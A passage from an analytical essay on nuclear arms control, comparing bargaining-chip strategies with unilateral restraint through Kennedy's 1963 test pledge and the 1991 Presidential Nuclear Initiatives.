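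Hayes explains that an intelligent opponent will not give up something for nothing, so A has to make the weapon credible by developing and testing it vigorously and telling the public why the country needs it. Each completed phase adds to the money already spent. Officers, officials and companies come to depend on the programme, and some people who hear that it is indispensable believe it.

In the table, A's weapon lowered B's no-deal payoff by 15 points. Suppose B thinks there is a 90% chance that A will deploy the weapon without a deal, and a 10% chance that A will find a way to keep it despite a deal. Agreeing then cuts B's chance of facing the weapon by 80 percentage points, which is worth 12 points. If the weapon becomes so popular in A's capital that the chance of A keeping it despite a deal rises to 80%, an agreement is worth only 1.5 points to B. An agreement is also worth 1.5 points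 if the weapon is so unpopular that B sees only a 20% chance of deployment without a deal, and still a 10% chance that A keeps it despite one.

The Reagan administration ran into this problem with the MX, a large new missile with ten warheads. In November 1982, NZPA's *MX an N-bargaining chip?* reported that members of Congress were asking whether Reagan intended to build the missile or bargain it away. The following June, according to the Wyoming State Tribune's *Congress Is Told MX Won't Be Scrapped* (1983), the administration answered that it would scrap the MX only if the Soviet Union gave up its medium and heavy missiles, which made the MX tradable in principle, but only for a very large concession.

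Some of Reagan's supporters opposed trading SDI for any Soviet concession. The Heritage Foundation's *Why SDI Is No Bargaining Chip* (1985) argued that no conceivable Soviet offer would justify giving up or delaying the programme, and that it should be a "lever" in the talks, not a chip. But if Moscow had believed that SDI would go ahead whatever it offered, it would have had little reason to offer anything.

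Woolf considers it contradictory to present one weapon both as proof of commitment and as an expendable bargaining chip. The usual solution is a dual-track strategy, in which a government builds up arms while offering limits, and promises to cut or cancel the buildup if the rival agrees. NATO did this in 1979, when it set a date for deploying new missiles in Europe and offered to negotiate in the meantime. Time magazine described Reagan's proposal to cut long-range missiles as a similar choice for Moscow, which could make sacrifices now or face a greatly increased American threat later.

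A conditional promise removes the logical contradiction, because A can firmly commit both to deploying if there is no deal and to stopping if there is one. The promise is still politically difficult to carry out, because the officials who make it have to keep the programme going through years of talks and then persuade its supporters to give it up. Cooper adds that the threat cannot be a bluff, so a government should not start such a programme unless it is prepared to deploy.

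### Do chips defeat the purpose of arms control?

Hayes made a broader objection in 1974. American officials said they wanted fewer weapons. They also insisted that any agreement leave the two sides equal, and they were building weapons to trade away as bargaining chips. He thought either policy alone was compatible with arms reduction, but the two together were enough to prevent it.

Suppose countries A and B have 1,000 missiles each. A starts building another 200 and offers to cancel them if B scraps 200 of its existing ones. B would be left with 800 against A's 1,000, so it refuses and starts building 200 of its own. The two then agree to cancel both programmes. They have spent money on two programmes and still have 1,000 missiles each. If the talks fail, or the treaty leaves out one of the programmes, at least one arsenal grows.

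Hayes thought this had already happened with MIRVs, separately aimed warheads carried on one missile. The United States tested them during the first strategic arms talks. After that, the Soviet Union would not accept a ban, because satellites could detect a test but could not count the warheads inside a finished missile. In *The bargaining chip theory*, a 1982 Christian Science Monitor article, a participant in arms talks complained that chips tended to produce "agreements to arm".

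The article also quoted two former chief American negotiators, Gerard Smith and Paul Warnke, who said that a country can justify a weapon it needs for its security without calling it a bargaining chip. Politicians are therefore most tempted to use the bargaining argument for weapons with a weak military case, which may also be the weapons a rival fears least.

Hayes wanted the United States to take public first steps instead and challenge the other side to match them. For example, it could retire its ageing B-52 bombers without replacing them or announce a schedule for withdrawing some nuclear forces from Europe. He presented this as a better bargaining strategy, not as unilateral disarmament.

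The main reply to Hayes is that his argument assumes the two sides start out roughly equal. If B has 1,500 missiles and A has 1,000, A can threaten to build 500 more unless B scraps 500. If B agrees, both end with 1,000 and A builds nothing. Cooper calls the general approach "arms racing from behind". He thinks a government should use new weapons only to close gaps, and should offer an equal balance as the alternative. He also argues that the United States did this before its main Cold War treaties, although Woolf disputes how much the American weapons had to do with those treaties.

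Hayes accepted that bargaining chips could stop an arms race. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1922, the United States gave up a huge shipbuilding programme in return for limits on other navies. But he thought no country had given up much, because Congress was unlikely to fund the American ships, Britain mostly scrapped vessels that were becoming obsolete, and Japan accepted a ceiling well above the size of its existing fleet.

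One difficulty with racing from behind is that both sides can believe they are behind. In the early 1980s, the United States worried about Soviet missiles while the Soviet Union worried about American missile defences. Cooper concedes that Russia's present buildup may have begun partly from a genuine fear of those defences, after the United States left the treaty that limited them. He considers the buildup's origin beside the point because Russia's leaders now value their lead, however they got it. But if they think they are catching up, they may treat new American weapons as a reason to build more.

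### Cooper's plan for Russia and China

Cooper criticizes recent American policy for offering talks without leverage. For more than a decade, he says, the United States has replaced ageing nuclear weapons with similar numbers of new ones and asked its rivals to negotiate, while Russia and China have expanded their arsenals. He wants the United States to adopt a dual-track strategy that pairs each kind of buildup with a corresponding offer.

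| The United States would | It would offer |
|---|---|
| Add 25–50 warheads to existing land-based missiles, and prepare to add many more | Equal limits for all three countries on warheads that are deployed or quickly deployable, at or below current American levels |
| Explore a new heavy missile able to carry ten warheads | A ban or low limit on heavy missiles |
| Explore nuclear versions of its manoeuvrable hypersonic weapons | An immediate freeze on such weapons, then a ban or low limit |
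| Develop a nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines, and station conventional medium-range missiles in Asia and more of Europe | A ban or low limit on land-based intermediate-range nuclear missiles |

Cooper timed the extra warheads for February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, was due to expire. He wanted the number to be small, because Russia also has thousands of warheads in storage and could add them to its missiles. Larger increases would depend on announced red lines. The United States would match any Russian expansion beyond the treaty's limits, and would start expanding its forces if China came within about 500 to 700 warheads of parity. American diplomats would also privately hint that an uncontrolled race might lead allies such as Japan and South Korea to build nuclear weapons.

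China could grow to parity without a contest, but it would have to accept inspections it has never allowed before. Russia would have to make cuts, so it would need to believe that it was going to lose its lead anyway. Cooper thinks the cost of competing might persuade Russia, which already spends almost 6% of its national income on its armed forces, compared with less than 3.5% for the United States. China officially spends 2% or less and has a far stronger economy, so the bargaining model implies that it is much more likely than Russia to respond with its own buildup.

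Having two rivals also makes it harder for the United States to build only where it is behind, because every warhead that narrows the gap with Russia widens the American lead over China. Daryl Kimball, an arms control advocate, has warned that China would then be tempted to speed up its own buildup. Cooper answers that China may already be building as fast as it can, and that a growing American arsenal might persuade it to settle for a negotiated balance.

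He also says that if the United States decides it needs as many weapons as Russia and China combined, neither will negotiate, because each would be agreeing to a large and permanent disadvantage. A weapon is therefore useful as a bargaining chip only if the government that builds it would accept a balance, a limit that some supporters of a buildup would reject.

Even then, Cooper expects both countries to reject the first American proposal, and thinks it would take at least a few years to bring them to serious talks. The buildup would start before any treaty was agreed, and might never lead to one. He recognises that supporters of arms control would suspect a trick, so he wants hawks in Washington to commit to specific treaty proposals before or when the buildup begins.

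## Kennedy's 1963 halt to atmospheric nuclear tests

Cooper would build first and expects to wait years for serious talks, whereas President Kennedy seemed to reach an agreement faster by starting with restraint. On 10 June 1963, he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Eight weeks later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), the halt "quickly led to" the treaty.

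The three countries had been arguing about a test ban for five years. They had also tried to stop testing without a treaty, but that had ended badly.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests unilaterally. This put the American government in an awkward position, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked his advisers whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three countries, including the Soviet Union, carried out final tests that September and October and then stopped.

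Before Eisenhower made his offer, a conference of scientists from both sides had reported on whether a ban could be monitored. They thought a network of 170 listening posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (equal to a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

Underground tests became the main obstacle to a permanent ban, because a buried explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. American scientists also worried that a country could cheat by muffling a bomb in a huge cavity, although a ten-kiloton test would need a hole of about a million cubic metres. Air Force analysts added to the doubts by greatly overestimating the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, a mistake that took years to find because their work was so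 secret.

Meanwhile, the moratorium was weakening. In December 1959, Eisenhower announced that the American commitment would lapse at the end of the month. The United States would be "free" to resume testing, though it would voluntarily hold back while talks continued. By early August 1961, Kennedy was telling his National Security Council that the country should clearly resume testing fairly soon, and his officials were preparing for tests in 1962 or later.

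The Soviet Union was the first to resume nuclear testing, on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, responded by proposing a ban on atmospheric tests, but the Soviet tests continued. Kennedy then ordered underground tests to resume, explaining afterwards that the Soviets "had spit in our eye three times." In October, the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, equivalent to 50 million tons of TNT.

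American officials learned to distrust unverified promises. When talks reopened in November, the new Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, refused to promise any restraint before there was a treaty, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department guide to the documents. *Time* reported early in 1962 that Kennedy wanted inspectors to look for preparations as well as tests. He worried that a government could secretly prepare a large series of tests during a moratorium and leave a rival that had trusted it months behind.

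That lesson was a little unfair to Moscow, since the United States had declared itself free to test 20 months before the Soviet Union did. In the Senate's 1963 debate, recorded in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, one speaker called the moratorium "merely a de facto suspension". He complained that the Soviets had broken it after long preparations, but noted that American laboratories had also kept working, which allowed the United States to conduct an underground test only two weeks later.

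Kennedy then tried something close to a dual-track strategy. In March 1962, he announced preparations for atmospheric tests. In early April, he and Macmillan made a last attempt to persuade Moscow to accept international verification. If it refused, American tests would begin at the end of the month. Moscow refused, and the United States tested in the Pacific from 25 April to 3 November. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in total in 1961 and 1962.

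### How the Moscow talks came about

In October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. In the letters that ended it, Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both spoke of returning to arms control. Two months later, Khrushchev again accepted the principle of inspections on Soviet soil. The argument shifted to how many there should be each year:

| | The United States and Britain wanted | The Soviet Union would accept |
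|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |

Kennedy was privately willing to settle for five or six inspections. But in March 1963, Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single one, and that the scientists who asked for them were trying to bring in spies. He had some grounds for suspicion, because Eisenhower's officials had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. The dispute was a clear case of the monitoring problem that Coe and Vaynman describe.

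With the negotiators stuck, the leaders wrote to each other directly. Kennedy's *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* of 11 April suggested sending a personal representative for informal talks. Four days later, Kennedy and Macmillan offered to send "very senior representatives" to Moscow to negotiate on the test ban, in a letter reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). Khrushchev agreed to the informal visit on 30 April and, by early June, before Kennedy made his pledge, to the test-ban talks as well. *Almost A Nuclear Summit* (1963), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, called his agreement to the talks surprising.

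### The speech and the first replies

On 10 June, in his *American University Commencement* speech in Washington, Kennedy (1963) asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and reminded them that at least 20 million Soviet people had died in the Second World War. He announced that the American, British and Soviet governments would soon hold high-level talks in Moscow on a comprehensive test ban. To show good faith, he said, the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He added that this pledge was no substitute for a binding treaty, but he hoped it would help to achieve one.

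So the pledge was a conditional moratorium without inspections, even though the previous moratorium had gone badly for the United States. Unlike that one, it covered only tests that the United States could detect from a distance. American acoustic sensors had picked up the first Soviet explosion of September 1961 almost as soon as it happened. The Soviet Union could still prepare a new series in secret, but it could not carry one out unnoticed.

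The Soviet Union responded quickly. Russia Matters reports that Soviet authorities stopped jamming the Voice of America so that people could hear the speech, and that *Pravda* and *Izvestia* printed it in full. Five days after the speech, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, according to Clinton St. Quarterly. The Soviet Union also agreed not to test in the atmosphere while negotiations continued. On 20 June, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for emergency messages between Washington and Moscow.

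Not all of these should be counted as answers to the pledge. Kennedy's staff had informally consulted the Soviets before the speech, so Moscow had time to plan a friendly reception. Kennedy mentioned the hotline in the speech as already proposed. Clinton St. Quarterly also concedes that many of that summer's gestures mattered more psychologically than strategically, and that neither side gave up anything that would limit its later choices.

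### What the pledge cost

Kennedy suffered modest political damage at home. The Council on Foreign Relations recalls that the *Columbus Dispatch* called the speech an "appeasement cue". Craig Hosmer, a Republican spokesman on test-ban policy, complained in The Press' *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed* (1963) that "nothing is accomplished by soft positions" when dealing with Communists.

The military sacrifice was smaller still. On 18 June, eight days after the speech, White House and Atomic Energy Commission officials met to discuss test preparations. Kennedy wanted to avoid anything before or during the Moscow talks that would damage them if it became public. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Decisions, June 19* (1963) records their decision that preparations for atmospheric tests overseas could continue, with "careful management" to keep them quiet. A programme of naval airport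 improvements would serve as a "cover story" for the work on Johnston Island in the Pacific. The officials also tentatively agreed to schedule no underground test of 50 kilotons or more before September. Nobody announced this small additional sacrifice, so it could not serve as an invitation to Moscow.

This was close to what Americans had accused the Soviets of doing before September 1961. It was sensible insurance, which Osgood's rules allow. But it made the pledge weak evidence of American intentions, because a government that planned to resume testing in the autumn could have made the same promise and quietly continued the same construction.

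American officials had their own reasons for suspicion that month. On 21 June, Kennedy told Macmillan about a second suspicious event near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, according to the document list in the Office of the Historian's *June 1963*. Macmillan advised him on limiting the damage if the news leaked, and the two leaders went ahead with the talks.

### The treaty and what it left free

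On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. His proposal avoided the inspection problem by leaving out underground tests. Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, the American and British negotiators, met him in Moscow on 15 July and said they would still prefer to ban all tests. Khrushchev withdrew even his earlier offer of two or three inspections, and the three governments settled on the limited ban.

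The negotiators needed only ten days to finish the text, because the United States and Britain had drafted a similar treaty in August 1962. The Americans dropped a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and the Soviets accepted one allowing a country to withdraw. The three countries signed on 5 August, the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it came into force on 10 October.

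The treaty stopped the superpowers from testing in the open air, which Burr and Montford consider a major success for public health. It did much less to restrain their weapons programmes. In August, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission were already preparing a series of larger underground tests, and such tests later became routine for both superpowers. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, concludes that the treaty did little to limit their arms race, although it helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. France and China refused to sign. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and tested in the atmosphere another 22 times by 1980.

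Some of the underground testing was a concession to win military support for the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, could probably have blocked the treaty in the Senate. They supported it only after the White House accepted their conditions, which covered nuclear testing and better monitoring of other countries' tests. The government also kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff ready to resume atmospheric tests in an emergency until 1993, at a total cost of between $1.6 billion and $3 billion.

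### Was it a trial of Osgood's plan?

The best-known argument for the pledge comes from the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's *The Kennedy Experiment* (1970), which treated the events of 1963 as a real-world trial of gradual, reciprocated steps. The United States moved first, the Soviet Union replied, and a treaty followed. In passages quoted by Clinton St. Quarterly, Etzioni noted that the critics' warnings did not come true. The United States instead faced an unexpected problem when the Soviets began offering initiatives of their own. Washington was "put on the spot" because it had to answer them or let the new mood fade.

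The diplomatic record supports this part of his account. At the first Moscow meeting, Khrushchev proposed freezing military budgets at their 1963 levels and limiting the forces stationed in the two Germanies. He also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Harriman and Hailsham listened politely and steered him back to testing. The State Department disliked the non-aggression pact because it might imply accepting the division of Germany, and that acceptance would split the Western alliance.

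By autumn, the exchange was slowing down. Etzioni attributed this to American officials' sense that public hopes for further agreements were too high, West Germany's increasingly bitter objections, and the approaching election year. The two governments did outline an agreement by the end of 1963 to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit, which became part of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. But the American government did not follow the test ban with the larger steps that Osgood's plan called for.

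The Kennedy administration probably never intended to follow GRIT. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said many years later that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Bidgood thinks Kennedy did use the approach, and found that Kennedy's papers list Osgood's 1962 book, including a copy sent by a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan. This shows that the book reached the White House, but not that Kennedy read it.

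Bundy's account doesn't rule out Etzioni's reading, since a first step could draw a reply whether or not Kennedy was acting on a theory. But it limits what the episode can show. Kennedy made a single conditional pledge rather than the long series of steps Osgood proposed, and the Soviet Union had already agreed to talk. Nobody found out whether the United States would have persisted without a Soviet reply, or whether persistence would have worked.

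### Other reasons for the treaty

The talks were already arranged, so the pledge cannot explain why they took place, but it might help explain what happened in them. Until late spring, Khrushchev had flatly rejected a treaty that left both sides free to test underground, but three weeks after the speech he was asking for one. The other explanations also have to account for this change.

Public fear of fallout helps explain which tests the treaty banned. In 1954, a huge American test in the Pacific spread radioactive ash over the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. *From Activism to Apathy* recounts that by 1959, radioactive strontium was turning up in American wheat and milk. An official American study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Khrushchev thought that a ban in three environments would satisfy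 world opinion, and he was largely right. But people had feared fallout for years, so that fear does not explain why he changed his mind in the summer of 1963.

The missile crisis has a similar weakness as an explanation for the treaty. It made both leaders more anxious for an agreement, but the talks of January 1963 still failed, and in March Khrushchev was as stubborn as ever. The crisis may have been necessary, but it was not enough.

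Both countries had also just finished large series of tests, so neither gave up much by pausing. This fits Bidgood and Revill's conclusion that a rival is more likely to reciprocate when the two sides are at similar stages of modernising their forces. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had also advised Kennedy in 1962 that a limited ban would let the United States go on testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. Still, the finished series explain a pause better than they explain a permanent ban. In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs still wanted an energetic programme of tests "in all environments", and Kennedy expected another round if the talks failed.

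The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing fits the timing best. China was close to building a bomb. In July, while Harriman was negotiating in Moscow, a Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping was also there, attacking Soviet policy. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the talks includes a telegram of 18 July in which Harriman reported that Khrushchev's "first preoccupation" was his battle with the Chinese, and that he wanted to isolate them as the one country refusing to give up atmospheric tests. At a party, the Soviet foreign minister's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would be a way to call China to account when it tested its first bomb.

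Harriman presented this as a theory he was "beginning to piece together". The CIA thought Khrushchev also wanted calm in Europe so that he could cut defence spending. But China gave him a reason to want a treaty quickly, even one that did not ban underground tests.

### How much credit the pledge deserves

Khrushchev provided the best evidence for an American contribution. A second *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian records that on 26 July he told Harriman that Kennedy's speech was the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt". Burr and Montford also credit the speech and the secret letters that preceded it with breaking the ice. However, Khrushchev was praising the positions Kennedy had taken in the speech as a whole. Kennedy had spoken respectfully of the Soviet people and told Americans that their own attitudes were part of the problem, which was politically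 riskier than putting off tests that the country was not about to carry out.

In the spring of 1962, Kennedy threatened to test unless Moscow accepted international verification, but no treaty followed. He got one in July 1963, after promising not to test. This rough comparison counts against Hosmer's claim that soft positions never work, but it is weak evidence that the pledge helped, because Kennedy had also dropped his demand for international verification.

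Bargaining chips do not explain the result much better. Kennedy allowed Harriman to offer to give up a planned NATO nuclear fleet, which Soviet leaders feared would bring West Germany closer to having the bomb, in exchange for progress on China or on the spread of nuclear weapons. But Khrushchev and his foreign minister showed no interest in discussing the spread of nuclear weapons, and the fleet was not part of the final bargain.

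The pledge probably deserves a small share of the credit for the treaty. It kept an American test from spoiling the talks and gave Khrushchev a public sign of goodwill to cite when he dropped his demand for a complete ban. The three governments would quite likely have reached the same treaty without it, because the talks were already arranged, a draft was ready and China was close to a bomb. The pledge achieved nothing on inspections. Before the speech Khrushchev had offered to allow two or three a year, and five weeks after it he offered none.

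## The 1991 Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

President George H. W. Bush gave up much more than Kennedy, who had held back tests that he was not about to carry out. On 27 September 1991, Bush announced that the United States would destroy or lock away most of its tactical nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. In *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, Corin estimates that the exchange took perhaps 17,000 weapons out of service, more than any earlier agreement had. The historian Raymond Garthoff, cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed*, saw the exchange as an arms race running in reverse. Osgood had described his plan in almost the same way.

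### Why Bush did not wait for a treaty

On 31 July 1991, the two countries signed START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that had taken about a decade to negotiate. It did not cover tactical weapons. In August, a group of Soviet officials detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed within 72 hours. According to Corin, American intelligence noticed "anomalies" in the Soviet missile forces during the coup, and officials in Washington were not sure who controlled the arsenal.

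American officials worried even more about what would happen if the Soviet Union broke up. Several republics with nuclear weapons on their soil were moving towards independence. The figure in the title of the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016) includes only long-range warheads. It leaves out tactical weapons, which American officials thought were especially likely to fall into the wrong hands.

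A treaty on these weapons might have taken years, and the government that signed it might not have survived to carry it out. Bush asked his advisers for proposals in early September and announced the result three weeks later. Another advantage is that a president can take such steps without the approval of Congress, as *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* points out (Sokov and Potter, 2018).

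With hindsight, Corin thinks many of the fears were exaggerated. Soviet commanders shared these fears, and by early 1991 they had already brought tactical weapons back to Russia from every republic except Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

Bush also had reasons that had little to do with the coup. The federal deficit had reached $200 billion by 1990, and he wondered whether military cuts could save money. Many of the weapons also had little support. A study for General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had recommended scrapping nuclear artillery shells, which were expensive, prone to trouble, and largely obsolete because conventional weapons had become more accurate. According to Bidgood and Revill, the Navy was already interested in taking nuclear cruise missiles off its surface ships, and pressure was growing within NATO to withdraw tactical weapons from Europe.

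The Pentagon's civilian leaders were less keen. Paul Wolfowitz, its policy chief, had opposed the artillery recommendation. Dick Cheney, the Defense Secretary, and his staff thought keeping such weapons abroad was essential to reassure allies. But Bush clearly meant to go ahead, and the former American official Susan Koch recalls in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that they could not refuse.

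*Following START* (Fuhrmann and Early 2008) tested five theories of international politics and decision-making against the record. It found that no explanation was complete without Bush himself, and that the initiatives were best explained by prospect theory, a psychological theory that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Offered $500 or a coin toss for $1,000, most people take the $500. But if they must either lose $500 or toss a coin to lose $1,000 or nothing, many prefer the coin toss.

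Under the theory, Bush would have felt in 1991 that he was choosing between losses. If he did nothing, the Soviets might lose control of their warheads. Cutting American forces first was a gamble, but it might prevent that.

This explanation works only if the cuts were risky, as Fuhrmann and Early believe. But Bush gave up weapons that much of his own military did not want, and he kept a powerful deterrent. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended* pointed out the next day that a Trident missile submarine, which his plan left alone, could still destroy the Soviet Union's 50 largest cities within half an hour. An ordinary weighing of advantages and disadvantages could have led him to much the same decision.

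### What each side promised

The main steps that the two leaders promised to take were:

| | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical weapons on land | Destroy all ground-launched weapons, including artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and nuclear mines. Store air-defence warheads and destroy some of them |
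| Tactical weapons of the navy | Remove them from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. Destroy many and store the rest | Remove them from the same places. Destroy some and store the rest |
| Long-range bombers | Take all of them off alert | Take them off alert and store their weapons |
| Long-range missiles | Take those due for retirement under START off alert | Take 503 land-based missiles off alert, and retire three more submarines with 48 launchers |
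| New weapons | Cancel a rail-based version of the MX, a small mobile missile and a new short-range missile for aircraft | Cancel a small mobile missile and a new short-range missile for bombers. Stop modernising rail-based missiles |

Bush said he would carry out his list whether or not Moscow responded. He then invited the Soviet Union to take parallel steps, which he specified in much more detail than Osgood would have advised. He asked it to destroy its ground-launched tactical weapons, take such weapons off its ships, keep its mobile missiles at their bases and stop developing land-based missiles with multiple warheads. In a shorter 2018 paper, Koch notes that only two of Bush's proposals depended on a Soviet response. One was for U.S.-Soviet talks, and the other was for a formal agreement, which became the START II treaty, to eliminate all long-range land-based missiles with multiple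 warheads.

Bush also departed from Osgood's plan by starting with a very large step, but he gave Moscow advance notice. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev on the morning of the announcement, and Bush telephoned Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, before going on television. Allied governments also learned of the plan only hours beforehand, too late for detailed consultation.

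Gorbachev's cuts matched the American ones and sometimes went further, according to History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). He promised to reduce long-range warheads to 5,000, below the 6,000 that START allowed, and to stop nuclear tests for a year.

Gorbachev also made conditional offers. If the United States did the same, the Soviet Union would destroy all its tactical naval nuclear weapons, not just some, and move the nuclear bombs and missiles of its front-line tactical aircraft into central storage. The United States did not go that far, and kept some nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe.

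By the second exchange, in January 1992, the Soviet Union no longer existed. On 28 January, Bush told Congress that the United States would stop producing the B-2 bomber, the MX and new warheads for submarine missiles. Yeltsin replied the next day, confirming that Russia would keep existing arms control commitments. He said it would stop making its current types of air- and sea-launched long-range nuclear cruise missiles, and offered to destroy all the sea-launched missiles of this kind that it already had.

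### Why Moscow answered

Gorbachev replied quickly despite some resistance. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that many senior Soviet politicians and officers doubted the American offer was genuine and had to be persuaded. Bush's promise to act regardless probably made them easier to persuade, because they did not have to trust him to keep his side of a bargain.

The Soviet government also had its own reasons to cut. In a November 1991 assessment, published in the Center for History and New Media's *CIA briefing on Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces*, the CIA attributed the speed and content of the reply to the high priority Soviet officials gave nuclear security. Destroying the artillery shells and short-range missile warheads would remove most of the tactical warheads left in the republics outside Russia. The CIA thought Gorbachev also wanted to re-establish himself as a credible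 negotiating partner after the coup.

Money also mattered. Bidgood and Revill cite a Soviet official's estimate that the October measures would save about 11 billion roubles, a significant share of the military budget. Some officials wanted to save even more by scrapping the country's entire force of nuclear bombers, but the defence minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, a former air force officer, rejected this.

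Neither payoff table in the first section describes this situation well. Bush preferred to cut tactical weapons even if Moscow kept its own, and Soviet leaders wanted many of theirs under tighter control whatever Washington did. Each government still had to overcome suspicion, but neither was giving up something it badly wanted to keep.

### How much the initiatives changed

Joshua Handler, a researcher at Princeton, estimated the size of both tactical arsenals before the initiatives and ten years later. Corin reports his figures, from which the percentages here follow:

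| Tactical warheads | 1991 | 2001 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,165 | 1,670 | 77% |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 15,000–21,700 | 3,590 | 76–83% |

The United States removed about 5,500 weapons, and Moscow removed at least 11,400. But Moscow had started with many more, and in 2001 it still had about twice as many as the United States.

Both countries also withdrew their weapons quickly. Russia had withdrawn its tactical weapons from all other countries by the spring of 1992. By July, the United States had removed all of its own from South Korea and all but an estimated 180 bombs from Europe. The number of American Navy units certified to use nuclear weapons eventually fell from 200 to 38.

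The whole American stockpile, including long-range weapons, roughly halved over the same period, from about 21,400 warheads in 1990 to about 11,000 in 1994, according to figures the US government later declassified. The initiatives cannot account for all of this. The stockpile had already fallen to about 19,000 by the end of September 1991, three days after Bush's speech. It then fell by another 5,300 in a single year, the largest annual drop of the period, but START and the retirement of old weapons also contributed to the later cuts.

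Sceptics argue that most of the tactical weapons would have been retired even without the initiatives. The United States had already retired its portable nuclear mines and several types of short-range missile, and had dropped plans to modernise its nuclear artillery. The CIA noted that Soviet withdrawals from Eastern Europe over the previous two years had sharply reduced the number of tactical nuclear systems facing NATO. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that the weapons Gorbachev and Yeltsin promised to dismantle would have become obsolete and been scrapped anyway.

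This argument is strong on the final size of the arsenals but weaker on timing. The main danger in late 1991 was that weapons would be in the wrong place when the Soviet Union broke up, and gradual cuts over ten years would not have addressed it. Under the initiatives, the Soviet leadership publicly ordered commanders to collect and destroy tactical weapons while there was still a central government. But the commanders had begun moving the weapons before Bush spoke, and they might have finished in time without him.

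Bidgood and Revill think the exchange helped prepare the way for START II, which never came into force, and for American and Russian cooperation on nuclear security. Gorbachev's year without tests also prompted members of Congress from both parties to propose a pause in American testing, which became law in October 1992. The United States was still observing a moratorium when Bidgood and Revill wrote in 2026.

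### Promises that nobody could check

The two governments did not agree on any inspections or exchange of data. Their pledges were also not legally binding, so either could have dropped them without telling the other.

Even the American record is confusing. According to Handler, the United States promised to eliminate all 850 of its warheads for the Lance, a short-range missile, but documents released later showed that it had dismantled 1,170 by 1997.

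The Soviet record is much harder to check because Moscow never published a precise figure for 1991. Handler's low and high estimates differ by 6,700 warheads, nearly twice as many as he thought Russia had left in 2001. Gorbachev also promised to destroy "some" naval and air-defence weapons without saying how many, so outsiders had no number to check against. The CIA doubted from the start that he could carry out everything he had announced.

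Russia told an international conference in 2000 that it had fully carried out its pledges on tactical weapons, including their removal from surface ships and multipurpose submarines. There were no inspections to verify this, and Corin describes recurrent suspicion, and occasional accusations, that one side or the other was not keeping its word.

The size of Russia's current tactical arsenal is still uncertain. U.S. Strategic Command said in 2026 that Russia had up to 2,000 tactical warheads, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* cites an independent estimate of 1,477 and quotes a State Department report that found no sign of a large increase.

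The pledges allowed Russia to keep many air-delivered and naval weapons, so a stock of that size does not prove that it broke its promises. Nuclear warheads for the army's short-range missiles would be much harder to reconcile with Gorbachev's promise to destroy all such warheads. But several of Russia's newer missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so observers cannot tell which kind a missile has by looking at it.

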